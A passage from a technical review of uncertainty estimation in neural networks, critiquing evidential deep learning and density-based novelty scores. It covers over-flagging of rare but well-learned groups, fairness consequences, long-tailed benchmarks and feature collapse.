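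Posterior Network's entropy term counteracts this. But a Bayesian prior applies once to the whole data set, so its influence fades as data arrive, while the loss applies the entropy term to every training example. Bengs and colleagues conclude that a large λ keeps the report too vague however large the data set, and that a small λ makes it completely certain at once. The second conclusion is wrong because, as Shen and colleagues found, the proofs set the entropy of a point mass to 0 when it should be minus infinity. Any λ above zero therefore rules out complete certainty. The correct solution is the formula above, in which λ fixes the spread at every sample size.

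The simulations in the 2022 paper don't illustrate this behaviour either. With λ = 10, the entropy of the best report falls by 1.66 bits when the number of tosses rises from 1,000 to 10,000, and by another 1.66 bits when it rises to 100,000. The entropy of an ordinary posterior falls at the same rate, because its width shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Bengs and colleagues therefore seem to have applied the penalty once to the whole data set in their simulations, rather than once per toss.

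A different loss wouldn't help. A loss is strictly proper if every learner expects to do best by reporting their own beliefs and worse by reporting anything else. The log loss is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities. But Anna, Ben and Carla all put the chance of heads at ½, even though they hold very different beliefs about the coin. All three therefore expect the same loss from any given report. The best report for Anna is also the best for Carla, so no loss on single labels can give both a strict incentive to report their beliefs honestly.

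Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) try to prove the stronger claim that, for two broad groups of losses, honesty isn't even among the best strategies. They acknowledge that the groups don't cover every possible loss. The theorem is too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the averaged prediction meets the conditions for one of the groups, but an honest report minimises it in expectation. This loss is still no use for learning second-order distributions, because it gives the beliefs of Anna, Ben and Carla the same score.

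Two labels for the same input would distinguish Anna, Ben and Carla. Anna expects two tosses of the coin to match half the time, Ben two thirds of the time and Carla always. A loss on pairs of labels could therefore reward Carla for reporting her own beliefs instead of Anna's, but few training sets contain repeated labels.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) examines networks trained with a loss that depends only on the averaged prediction. Dirichlet parameters of (9, 1), (90, 10) and (900, 100) all give the first class an average probability of 0.9 and have the same loss, so the labels don't determine the amount of evidence. In statistical terms, the amount of evidence is non-identifiable. When Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights, the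 predicted Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs.

They also compare evidential networks with a reference distribution. To obtain it, they train an ordinary network separately on each of 100 fresh samples of data and record how much the predictions vary. The evidential networks' uncertainty differed substantially from this reference, especially where there were no training data, and it depended on λ. Their theorem on the penalised loss proves only that the two distributions differ for some λ at some input. Like an ensemble, the reference can't reveal a mistake that every retrained network makes.

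### Which objections reach a density fitted after training

| Objection | Posterior Network | Density fitted after training |
|---|---|---|
| The weight λ sets the amount of evidence | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| The labels leave the amount of evidence undetermined | Doesn't apply, because the loss isn't computed from the averaged prediction alone | Doesn't apply |
| The count depends on the scale of the features | Applies | Applies once someone multiplies the density by N and treats it as a count |
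| Neighbours may have different class probabilities | Applies | Applies if density stands for knowledge of the answer |
| The same labels shaped the features | Applies | Applies if density stands for knowledge of the answer |

The results on second-order losses don't apply to a density like DDU's, because it estimates a real distribution. The training examples' feature vectors are samples from that distribution, and maximum likelihood rewards a model for matching it. Nobody can observe samples from a learner's ideal second-order distribution in the same way. But the density is exempt only because it describes where the inputs lie, not the class probabilities. To infer anything about class probabilities from it, an engineer has to choose a volume, which amounts to a prior belief about how quickly the answer changes across feature space. Bengs and colleagues similarly conclude in both papers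 that learning about one's own uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior.

An intermediate option is to train the encoder first and fit Posterior Network's flows afterwards, so that the loss can no longer move the features to produce more evidence. Charpentier and colleagues tried this with batch normalisation. Detection of the missing classes fell from 89% to 72% on the motor data but rose from 98.1% to 99.9% on the data set with 2,310 examples. They found joint training better in general, though these two results are not enough to establish that.

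The critics suspect that evidential networks produce novelty scores. Jürgens and colleagues conjecture that the networks' scores for foreign inputs are density estimates in feature space. Shen and colleagues compare the networks to an existing type of detector, which trains a network to give a large total output on familiar inputs and a small one on foreign inputs. In their tests on small colour photographs, lowering λ, which raises the target evidence, always improved detection. Posterior Network's explicit densities had no clear advantage over a network that outputs the parameters directly, and Shen and colleagues found that methods with density models can perform poorly even at moderate dimensions. If the critics are right, good detection results do not support interpreting the evidence as a count.

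### Defences and repairs

Some researchers accept the criticism but keep the method. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, predict clicks on search results from the probability that the user looks at a position and the probability that the item there is relevant, and they learn a beta distribution for each. They show that complete certainty maximises the likelihood in their setting too. Following a 2023 paper by Meinert and colleagues, they still defend evidential learning as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for epistemic uncertainty. This defence is fair if the proxy only has to rank predictions, but weaker if an agent compares the proxy with a fixed threshold, because its size then matters as well.

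*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more principled defence. It uses a generalised form of Bayesian updating in which each observation can count as τ observations instead of one, and shows that the usual evidential loss corresponds to such an update with τ = 1/λ. On this account, an evidential network's output is a legitimate posterior with an adjustable strength of evidence. The same framework covers changes others had made separately. For example, MERIT, a 2025 method for grading liver fibrosis, replaces the uniform prior with the class frequencies in the data, which changes what the model predicts without evidence but not how much evidence it has.

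Liu and colleagues concede that the uncertainty does not go to zero with unlimited data. They call it distributional uncertainty and reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights, which a single trained network leaves out. To support the new name, they show that their score, the prior strength divided by the total evidence, closely tracks mutual information and variance computed from the same Dirichlet distribution. But all three are roughly inversely proportional to the total evidence, so they agree mostly because of how they are defined. Liu and colleagues also computed an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, which changed differently as they corrupted the images.

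Their own version adjusts τ during training by dividing a constant by a running sum of the evidence over the epochs (passes through the data). They describe this as controlling the effective sample size, but the sum grows with the length of training, not the number of examples. The method detects foreign inputs well, reaching 93% on house numbers against 78% for Posterior Network. However, the gain may not come only from how the method treats evidence. They took the competing figures from earlier papers and released models, and their classifier was also more accurate, at 90% against 85%.

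Shen and colleagues propose training several ordinary classifiers on different subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This avoids the impossibility argument because the network is trained on samples of whole probability vectors instead of single labels. Its uncertainty did fall as the training set grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting both foreign inputs and misclassified ones. The method requires training the extra classifiers, but the finished network still runs in a single pass. The resulting pseudo-counts measure how much the classifiers agree, so a mistake they all share still adds to the counts.

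## Rare but well-learned inputs that score as unknown

Density reflects the share of the training data that lies near an input, not the number of examples. A small share of a large data set can still be many examples, so a density score can mark a whole group of inputs as unknown even though the model handles them well.

### One per cent of a million

Suppose a model has a million training inputs, 990,000 from a majority group and 10,000 from a minority. In feature space each group forms a round normal cluster with variance 1 in every direction, and the two clusters lie far apart. An engineer fits exactly the right density,

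q(z) = 0.99 N(z; μ_1, I) + 0.01 N(z; μ_2, I).

The clusters have the same shape and differ only in weight, so the density at the minority's centre is 1/99 of the density at the majority's. The log density there is ln 99 ≈ 4.6 nats lower, and this gap would be the same with a billion inputs.

With two features, the effect on the flags follows in three steps.

1. In a two-dimensional normal cluster, take a random member's density as a fraction of the density at the centre. This fraction is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A threshold at a fraction t of the majority's peak therefore flags a share t of the majority.
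2. The minority's peak is only 1/99 as high, so the same threshold flags a share 99t of the minority, up to a maximum of 100%.
3. To flag 5% of all inputs, the engineer needs 0.99t + 0.01 = 0.05, which gives t ≈ 0.04. This threshold is about four times the minority's peak density.

The agent asks its mentor about essentially every minority input and about 4% of majority inputs. Only a very strict threshold helps. A threshold that flags 2% of all inputs still flags the whole minority, and one that flags 1% of all inputs flags half of the minority and 0.5% of the majority.

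Ten thousand examples may be plenty to learn from. DDU's network learned to label small photographs with 96% accuracy from 5,000 examples per class. Under the earlier scaling rule, posterior variance depends on density times data size, so the variance for the minority here is the same as it would be for the majority after about 10,000 inputs in total. If the minority's task is no harder, nearly all the flags on its inputs are false alarms.

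Collecting more minority data would reduce the flags only slowly. With the threshold unchanged, the agent would keep asking about more than half of the group until the model had about 86,000 minority examples.

### The same minority in 512 dimensions

Cluster weights matter much less when feature vectors have 512 entries, as they do in many image networks. The squared distance of a random member from its cluster's centre then averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32, so log density within each cluster has a standard deviation of about 16 nats. A gap of 4.6 nats is small by comparison, and a threshold that flags 5% of all inputs flags about 8% of the minority.

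The spread of the clusters matters more. If the minority cluster is 5% wider in every direction, its log density falls by a further 512 × ln 1.05 ≈ 25 nats, and the flag rate rises to about 54%. If it is 5% narrower, the rate falls to about 0.2%. Both changes can occur without affecting how well the model knows the answers.

Small classes also give poor estimates of their shape. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) points out that a covariance matrix estimated from n examples has a rank of at most n − 1. With 50 examples and 512 features, the estimate shows no variation in at least 463 directions. Engineers usually add a small constant to the variance in every direction to make the matrix invertible. If that constant is 0.01 and the true variance is 1, a new member of the class gets a squared distance of more than 46,000, where a good estimate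 would give about 512. More data fixes the estimate without changing the network's weights.

### A subgroup hidden inside a class

The minority in the example had its own Gaussian, but a method that fits one Gaussian per class doesn't give a separate one to a subgroup that shares its label with a larger group. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, found several subgroups of this kind. In a standard set of handwritten digits, only 6% of the fours have a closed triangular top and 13% of the sevens have a bar through the stem. They estimate that fewer than 10% of the cats in a set of cat and dog photographs are light in colour.

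Suppose 1% of a class lies 10 units from the rest along one direction, and both parts have variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to the class has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 1.99 in that direction. The subgroup's centre then has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9.9²/1.99 ≈ 49, which lowers its log density by about 25 nats. If the subgroup had its own component, the drop would be only 4.6 nats. In 512 dimensions, a threshold that flags 5% of the class flags about 42% of the subgroup under the single Gaussian, compared with 8% if the subgroup has its own component. More data from the same distribution would not change this, because the fitted mean and variance depend on the subgroup's share of the class, not on how many examples it has.

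### Three kinds of rarity

Some rare inputs are also badly learned, and flagging those as unknown is correct. In *LoGex*, Müller and Hein (2024) used microscope images of tissue, keeping more than 1,000 training images for each of four classes and only ten for each of twelve others. An ordinary classifier trained on this set labelled about 44% of the rare-class images correctly, while one trained on the full data set reached 96%, so the first classifier lacked knowledge that more data could supply.

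Rare inputs are also harder on average. *Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) fits one Gaussian per class to late-layer features, with a shared covariance, and calls an input atypical if its density is low under every class. When the classifier gave typical and atypical inputs the same confidence, it was less accurate on the atypical ones, and so more overconfident about them. The paper also proves, for logistic regression on normally distributed inputs, that overconfidence grows with distance from the centre, though the effect is smaller with more data.

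An average of this kind can still include many inputs that the model knows. Paterson and colleagues used a related score, which is low when an input activates late-layer neurons that rarely fire for training images of the predicted class. It flagged 356 of 10,000 test digits. The network misclassified 40 of these, an error rate of 11% compared with 0.9% overall, and those 40 were nearly half of its 87 errors. But the other 316 were rare, or at least unusual, and correctly classified, so an agent using this score would have asked about eight known digits for every unknown one.

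The same pattern appears in the cat photographs, where the classifier had mislabelled only 19 of the 144 cats with unusually low scores. Light-coloured cats stood out among the low-scoring cats, but not among 25 randomly chosen cats that the classifier had mislabelled. When Paterson and colleagues added 705 pictures of light-coloured cats to the training set, the number of flagged test images fell from 190 to 10, but accuracy rose only from 89.5% to 90.3%. The old model had therefore already labelled most of the images that lost their flag correctly.

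After copies of existing triangular fours were added to the digit training set, the number of fours with a triangular top among the 25 lowest-scoring fours fell from eight to four. The copies contain no new evidence about how people write fours, although retraining on them gives those examples more weight. A density fitted to the enlarged set would also rise around the copied examples.

Third, an input may be rare because it is noisy, or a training example may look unusual for its class because someone mislabelled it. Density separates these cases poorly from real subgroups. In the calculation above, the class's fitted Gaussian would be the same if the 1% lying 10 units away were mislabelled dogs rather than light-coloured cats. *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-Center Loss* (2023) uses low density as one sign that a training example is noise, but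 states that genuine rare examples are extremely difficult to tell apart from noise. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes separating the two as a problem the field has yet to address.

The distinction matters because the mentor may also be unable to identify a badly blurred image or predict a coin toss. Researchers can test proposed ways of separating the cases by making some examples rare on purpose. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) uses training sets in which 20% of the examples have shuffled labels, 20% are atypical and 60% are typical, so the reason each example is difficult is known.

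### What long-tailed benchmarks measure

A data set is long-tailed if a few head classes have most of the examples and many tail classes have few. Researchers make long-tailed versions of standard image sets by deleting examples. In CIFAR-10-LT, which has ten classes, the largest class keeps 5,000 training images and the smallest keeps 50. In the usual test, a detector must separate images that belong to none of the training classes from a balanced set of images that do, so tail classes count as much as head classes.

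Raw feature distance can do worse than chance on this test. Peng and colleagues trained a simple classifier that labelled 84% of the balanced CIFAR-10-LT test set correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance computed from the same network's features had an AUROC of 46%, slightly below chance. One cause was that tail classes had longer feature vectors than head classes, by 13% to 49% in several networks. The extra length increases raw distance, so tail-class inputs score as more unknown.

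Dividing every feature vector by its length raised the AUROC to 78%. Also estimating one covariance matrix for all classes, instead of one per class, raised it to 86%. The shared covariance did not help without the division. The network and its knowledge were the same throughout, so a low score from the raw distance was hardly evidence of ignorance. Even with both changes, the distance barely beat a score computed from the classifier's outputs, which reached 85%.

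Other recent methods change the training or adapt during use:

| Method | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-100-LT | ImageNet-LT | What it needs besides labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 94.7 | 81.9 | 74.3 | Foreign images in training, a stream of test inputs |
| Feng and colleagues | 93.5 | 76.1 | 78.9 | Foreign images in training |
| Udayangani and colleagues | 97.4 | 85.1 | 74.8 | Foreign images in training, a pre-trained network |
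| Peng and colleagues | 85.7 | 78.4 | 100-class version only | Nothing |

The figures are AUROCs in per cent, from experiments with somewhat different foreign images and starting networks, so small differences mean little. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalized Outlier Distribution Adaptation* (Miao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) updates its estimate of what foreign inputs look like as the detector receives them. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) trains the network to pull tail classes together and push foreign images away from head classes. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) links images with similar features in a graph and refines each image's features using its neighbours. It also builds a graph from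 the test images, so the method doesn't directly suit an agent that must judge one input at a time.

An agent that relied on even the better detectors would often treat familiar inputs as unknown. To catch 95% of foreign images on ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes, Feng and colleagues' detector also flags 73% of the familiar ones. *VMF-GOS* (2026) still describes rare familiar images as liable to be mistaken for foreign ones, and *MARVEL* (2026), which deals with medical images, attributes the problem to shared models in which common classes dominate the features.

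These benchmarks count every flagged tail image as a mistake, even if the classifier mislabels it. Feng and colleagues' classifier labels only 23% of tail images correctly on CIFAR-100-LT, so an agent that asked about all of them would usually be right to ask. Asking would usually be unnecessary with Udayangani and colleagues' classifier, which labels 89% of tail images correctly on CIFAR-10-LT. To separate useful flags from unnecessary ones, researchers would have to report how often the classifier mislabels the flagged tail images.

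Medical researchers, by contrast, often want to flag rare conditions. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used photographs of 26 common skin conditions and 199 rare ones. The rare conditions had fewer than 100 cases each but together made up about a fifth of all cases. Mahalanobis distance detected rare conditions absent from training with an AUROC of 68%, compared with 72% for the classifier's highest class probability. Training the network to recognise other rare conditions as outliers raised the AUROC to 79%. Plain Mahalanobis distances also did worse than class probabilities on Müller and Hein's tissue images. They suspect that the means and covariances were unreliable because data were scarce. So density over-flags rare inputs in some settings and detects them poorly in others, even where they should be flagged.

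### When the rare inputs are people

If the rare group is a group of people, its members receive a disproportionate share of the false alarms. In the two-dimensional example, the minority makes up 1% of the inputs but a fifth of those flagged as unknown.

Studies of outlier detectors, which look for unusual records in a data set, found this effect early. *Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that a detector built around mainstream behaviour may pick out minorities significantly more often. *FairOD* (2020) reports that a minority's outlier scores rise as the groups become more unequal in size. It also describes a feedback loop in policing, where more flags lead to more patrols in an area, which lead to more flags. For an agent that learns from its mentor's answers, flags could instead lead to fewer flags, because each question adds a minority example to its data. The figure of 86,000 suggests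 that this correction would be slow.

Flag rates can differ between groups even when the data are accurate, as in the worked example, where the density is also exactly right. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) tested four detectors under differences in group size, under-representation, measurement noise and hidden group membership, and notes that such conditions can arise naturally. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) studied photographs of faces and proposes three reasons why detectors over-flag some groups: a group may be rare, as African Americans were in that research, making up under 15% of the images; its members may vary in ways that don't matter, such as their hats; or its labels may be wrong. Only the first reason concerns how much data the model has about the group.

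Uncertainty scores that don't use density can treat groups unequally in a different way. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five of the image and text data sets they tested. On a task that involved judging whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the inputs raised accuracy from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst. On photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as abstention increased, because the classifier was most confident where it was wrong.

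Jones and colleagues measured confidence by class probabilities and by dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network, so their results don't show how a density score would perform. They found a risk that the model acts on the group it classifies least accurately when it should abstain. An agent that uses density may instead hand over cases from a minority that it could have served well. In principle, density could even help in their setting by flagging rare patients whom the classifier misclassifies with high confidence, if the features set those patients apart.

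Handing over a case affects the person concerned. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines hypothetical systems for credit decisions and for predicting reoffending. If such a system withholds its uncertain predictions, members of under-represented groups more often wait for a manual review, and their result depends more on which official handles it. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could amount to unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. They prefer to show the official the prediction with a warning, although they say it is uncertain whether this improves decisions. An agent could do the same by proposing an action along with its question, which would also reduce the mentor's workload.

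### What each remedy needs to know

Engineers can change the threshold, the density or the training data, and the two-dimensional example shows what some of these changes achieve. The table compares the minority of 10,000 in a million with a minority of 100 in ten thousand. The model may well have failed to learn the smaller minority.

| Rule | What the engineer must know | Flagged, 10,000 examples | Flagged, 100 examples |
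|---|---|---|---|
| One density threshold, 5% of all inputs | Nothing more | 100% | 100% |
| A separate threshold for each group, 5% of each | The group of every input | 5% | 5% |
| Equal weights for all groups, 5% of all inputs | The group of every training input | 5% | 5% |
| Fewer than 100 examples per unit of area | How near and how many examples must be | 6% | 100% |

Separate thresholds require the agent to know which group a new input belongs to, and a truly novel input may belong to neither. Separate thresholds also make the flag rates equal even when the model has learned one group much less well than the other.

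Weighting classes equally removes the need to identify the rare group at run time. DDU would only have to drop its class weights π_c, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues' score has none. But equal weights help only if the rare group is a class of its own, not a subgroup within one. They also make a class with 100 examples look as familiar as one with a million.

Only the count distinguishes the two minorities. It is the pseudo-count from the previous section with the volume set to one unit of area, so it has the same problem of how to choose the volume. In 512 dimensions, the expected number of examples per unit of volume is about 10⁻¹⁹⁸ even at the majority's centre, so an engineer would have to count examples within a chosen radius instead.

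Another approach, the relative Mahalanobis distance, takes the squared distance to the nearest class and subtracts the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the data. In Müller and Hein's tests, it performed only as well as class probabilities. The example suggests that it can overcorrect. If the clusters lie 10 units apart, the minority's centre gets a relative distance of about −49 and the majority's centre about 0, so the minority now looks more familiar than the majority. A foreign input 10 units from the majority in a direction where the groups don't differ also gets about 0, because the two distances cancel. The method needs no labels other than the classes, but it assumes that foreign inputs differ from familiar ones in the same directions as the classes differ from each other.

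To add data, someone has to work out what is rare. Paterson and colleagues showed the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring images to nine small groups of volunteers. Eight groups spotted the triangular fours, and six noticed that the low-scoring cats were light. In *DynaSubVAE*, Behrouzi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) try to automate this step with a network that adds clusters as new patterns appear, without group labels. Giving a subgroup its own cluster would make its density fairer, but it wouldn't show whether the model knows the answers there. Their method also measures how much the prediction loss changes when an input moves to another cluster, but it computes that loss from the classifier's own labels, so it would miss a confident mistake.

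Testing the model on labelled examples it hasn't trained on is a more direct check. If it makes no mistakes on 300 such examples from the minority, we can be 95% confident that its error rate there is below 1%, however low the density. Someone has to identify the minority and label the examples first.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues use labelled held-out examples, without group information, to learn how much to adjust the classifier's confidence at each level of atypicality. They report that this improved the classification of skin lesions across skin tones without any record of skin tone. But the adjustment depends only on the classifier's output and the density, so a well-learned minority and a badly learned one with the same density and confidence get the same correction, which will be wrong for at least one of them.

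## Novel inputs that land in dense regions

A density score can also fail in the opposite direction and give a high value to an input unlike anything in the training data, so that the agent acts without asking. The fault may lie in the features and not in the density. Suppose a familiar input x and a novel input x′ have the same feature vector, f(x) = f(x′). Any score computed from features is some function s of that vector, so

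s(f(x)) = s(f(x′)).

This holds whether s is a Gaussian density, a normalising flow, a Mahalanobis distance or the posterior variance of a Bayesian last layer. No threshold on s can flag x′ without also flagging x. A better density estimator can't help, because the features it receives no longer contain the difference between the two inputs. Researchers call this feature collapse, whether the two feature vectors are identical or just too close to tell apart given the ordinary spread of the data.

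Suppose each input has two variables, x₁ and x₂. Two equally common classes have means of −5 and +5 on x₁, while x₂ has mean 0 in both, and all variances are 1. A foreign group matches the second class on x₁ but has a mean of 10 on x₂. A density fitted to both variables separates the foreign group from the familiar classes almost perfectly. But x₂ doesn't help tell the two classes apart, so a classifier can use f(x) = x₁ without losing any accuracy. The density of the familiar data on that feature has equal peaks at −5 and +5, so foreign inputs have the same distribution of scores as familiar ones and the AUROC is 50%.

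The proof applies to one feature map at a time. Two inputs with the same features at one layer of a network also have the same features at every later layer, but their features may differ at an earlier layer or in another network.

### What training discards

A classifier needs at most four bits of information about its input to name one of ten classes, while a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, therefore expects a classifier to remove information until only enough remains to determine the class. Real networks remove less than this. DDU could hardly have picked out house numbers if its features recorded only which animal or vehicle each image resembled.

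Still, ordinary training doesn't reward a network for keeping features it doesn't need to label the training set. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If every boat in the training set is on water, water alone may be enough to recognise a boat, and also learning the shape of the hull would barely lower the loss. A network that relies on water as a shortcut feature could place a car in a flooded street in the dense region of feature space that boats occupy.

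Long training also rearranges the features through neural collapse, which Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) describe in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*. It begins when the training error has stopped falling but the loss has not. The feature vectors of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means spread as far apart as possible, and the last layer comes to assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

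Neural collapse draws training inputs of the same class together in feature space, whereas feature collapse maps novel inputs to the same region as training inputs. If a class shrinks to a tight cluster and a foreign image lands slightly outside it, the Mahalanobis distance is large because the class's spread is so small. Detection fails only if the foreign image is drawn into the cluster too. That becomes more likely as the network learns to ignore differences within a class, but neural collapse doesn't guarantee it.

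Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how much a classifier's output can ignore. They used an invertible network, from whose output one can recompute the input exactly. The classifier reads one output entry per class and ignores all the others. They then constructed new images in three steps:

1. Run one image through the network and keep its class entries.
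2. Run a second image through it and keep the ignored entries.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards.

The resulting image looks like the second image, but the network gives it exactly the same probabilities over 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a common network of the time. Searching by gradient descent produced similar, though only approximate, matches in an ordinary network.

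However, these images were constructed, so they don't show how often a novel input collapses by chance. They also match only in the class entries. A density fitted to the network's whole output could still distinguish them, because an invertible network discards no information before the final step.

As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the class from the ignored entries, and they penalise the network when that classifier succeeds. This makes the class entries carry more of the information about known classes, but it doesn't train the network to keep information that would identify an unknown class. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to withstand tiny changes to their input were more vulnerable to changes that alter the true class but not the prediction.

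### Missing familiar features

Even if networks learn only what their task needs, they can still detect novel objects. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors succeed mainly because a novel object lacks familiar features, not because the network registers anything new. They study a simple score called the maximum logit. Each class has a logit, a weighted sum of the features, and an input is marked as novel if its highest logit is low.

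Novel objects tend to have shorter feature vectors than familiar ones and to gather near the centre of feature space, away from the clusters of known classes. In a network trained on six of the ten classes in a set of small photographs, images of the known classes activated about ten features above a given level, while images of the other four classes activated about six features.

Dietterich and Guyer also trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. They blurred the object in each familiar image to find which features respond to it. For the image with the strongest novelty signal, the logit was about 7.5 below its usual value. Features that normally respond to the known object and count in favour of its class accounted for 6.2 of this drop. Across all 857 novel images, the same kind of feature explained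 nearly all the variation in the score. The effect was reversed for the images with the weakest signal, because their novel objects activated these features more strongly than the average known object did.

Dietterich and Guyer extend the explanation to the Mahalanobis distance. It implies that density will fail when the network has no feature for what is new in an image. A van with smoke coming from its engine still has wheels, doors and a windscreen, so a network with no feature for smoke may place it among ordinary vans. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes the same difficulty with small defects in otherwise normal objects, and proposes a second score for novel features. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls a related problem the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier confidently mistakes new categories for similar known ones.

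### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues demonstrated such a mistake with a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network labelled these classes with 95% accuracy, but when it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Cats and dogs look different in the photographs, but the network did not need to learn that difference, because fur or a face is enough to tell a cat from a truck.

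Three classes are an unusually narrow training set, so Li and colleagues also tested networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. To measure how much of the error no feature score could remove, they trained an oracle, a classifier that receives the features of both familiar and foreign images, labeled as familiar or foreign. Real detectors don't get such labeled examples. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC on new images the irreducible error. Garrepalli had proposed the same diagnostic in 2022, along with a second version that trains the features on the novel classes to check whether the images and the network allow detection at all. Garrepalli found room for improvement in both the features and the scores.

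"Irreducible" is too strong a word for the error Li and colleagues measured, because their oracle is linear and density can separate groups that a linear classifier can't. Suppose that familiar inputs form clusters at −5 and +5 on a single feature, with variance 1, and that foreign inputs form a similar cluster at 0. A linear oracle gets an AUROC of 50%, while the distance to the nearest familiar centre gets about 99.9%. Dietterich and Guyer found that novel objects gather near the centre of the feature space, so something similar could happen with real features, although a linear classifier has far more room to separate groups when there are hundreds of features. The oracle's error may therefore overestimate how much the features overlap.

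With that reservation, larger models reduce the overlap but don't remove it. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on ImageNet images and images from other, often similar, categories. The largest, a version of DINOv2 that learned its features without labels from internet images, still had an oracle error above 5%. Practical scores did much worse than the oracle. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on this model's class outputs also accepted 45% to 56% of images from the other categories. An agent using such a score would ask about one in twenty familiar inputs and act alone on about half of the inputs from new categories.

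Much of the gap between the practical scores and the oracle comes from features that are irrelevant to the novelty. Suppose a foreign input differs from a familiar class by five standard deviations, but in only one of 512 feature directions. Distance along that direction alone gives an AUROC above 99.9%. Over all 512 directions, the shift adds only 25 to a squared distance whose standard deviation among familiar inputs is 32, so the AUROC falls to about 71% even though the features have not collapsed.

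Li and colleagues measured this effect by keeping only the feature directions that best revealed a given set of foreign images. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one foreign set worsened detection of two others, so an engineer can't choose them in advance without knowing which foreign images will appear. Fitting the density more accurately doesn't solve this problem. As Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a spherical one, the density described the familiar features less accurately but detected the foreign images better.

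Another approach is to train the network on examples of foreign inputs. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It classified bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like the known classes.

### Requiring the features to preserve distance

Several methods try to prevent collapse for all inputs at once with the bi-Lipschitz constraint:

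L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x, x′) for all x and x′,

where d is a distance between inputs and 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂. The lower bound provides sensitivity, since two different inputs can't share a feature vector. The upper bound provides smoothness, since a small change in the input can't move the features far. Without smoothness, the network would generalise poorly.

No network that compresses its input can satisfy the lower bound everywhere. A small colour photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and no continuous function maps every possible list of 3,072 numbers to a different list of 512. But defenders of the constraint need it to hold only among images that an agent might encounter.

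One way to encourage moderate sensitivity to input changes is the gradient penalty used in DUQ, which adds a term to the loss when the output responds too strongly or too weakly to small changes in a training input. The penalty is slow to compute, and Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024) point out in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* that the trained network may still violate the constraint.

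DDU uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's weights can stretch a vector. This alone gives only an upper bound. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x). If g multiplies distances by at most c, with c below 1, the whole layer multiplies them by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For 16 such layers with c = ½, the factor can be anywhere between about 0.000015 and 657, so a foreign image could satisfy the lower bound and still lie extremely close to a familiar one. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi show that layer-by-layer limits are loose by fitting the line y = 50x. A spectrally normalised network needed a nominal limit of about 100 to fit it, although 50 should have been enough. They propose an architecture in which two parameters directly set the bounds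 for the whole network.

Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that limits of this kind can even increase collapse. They cite a theorem that a function with a small upper bound L₂ concentrates its values around their mean. But dividing every feature vector by 100 also concentrates the values, without changing how the Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs. The relevant quantity is how close foreign inputs come to familiar ones, relative to the spread of the familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues instead compare each feature vector with a set of learned reference points. They describe the result as distance-preserving, but their proposition gives only an upper bound, which a function that maps every input to one point would also satisfy.

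### Pixels and meaning

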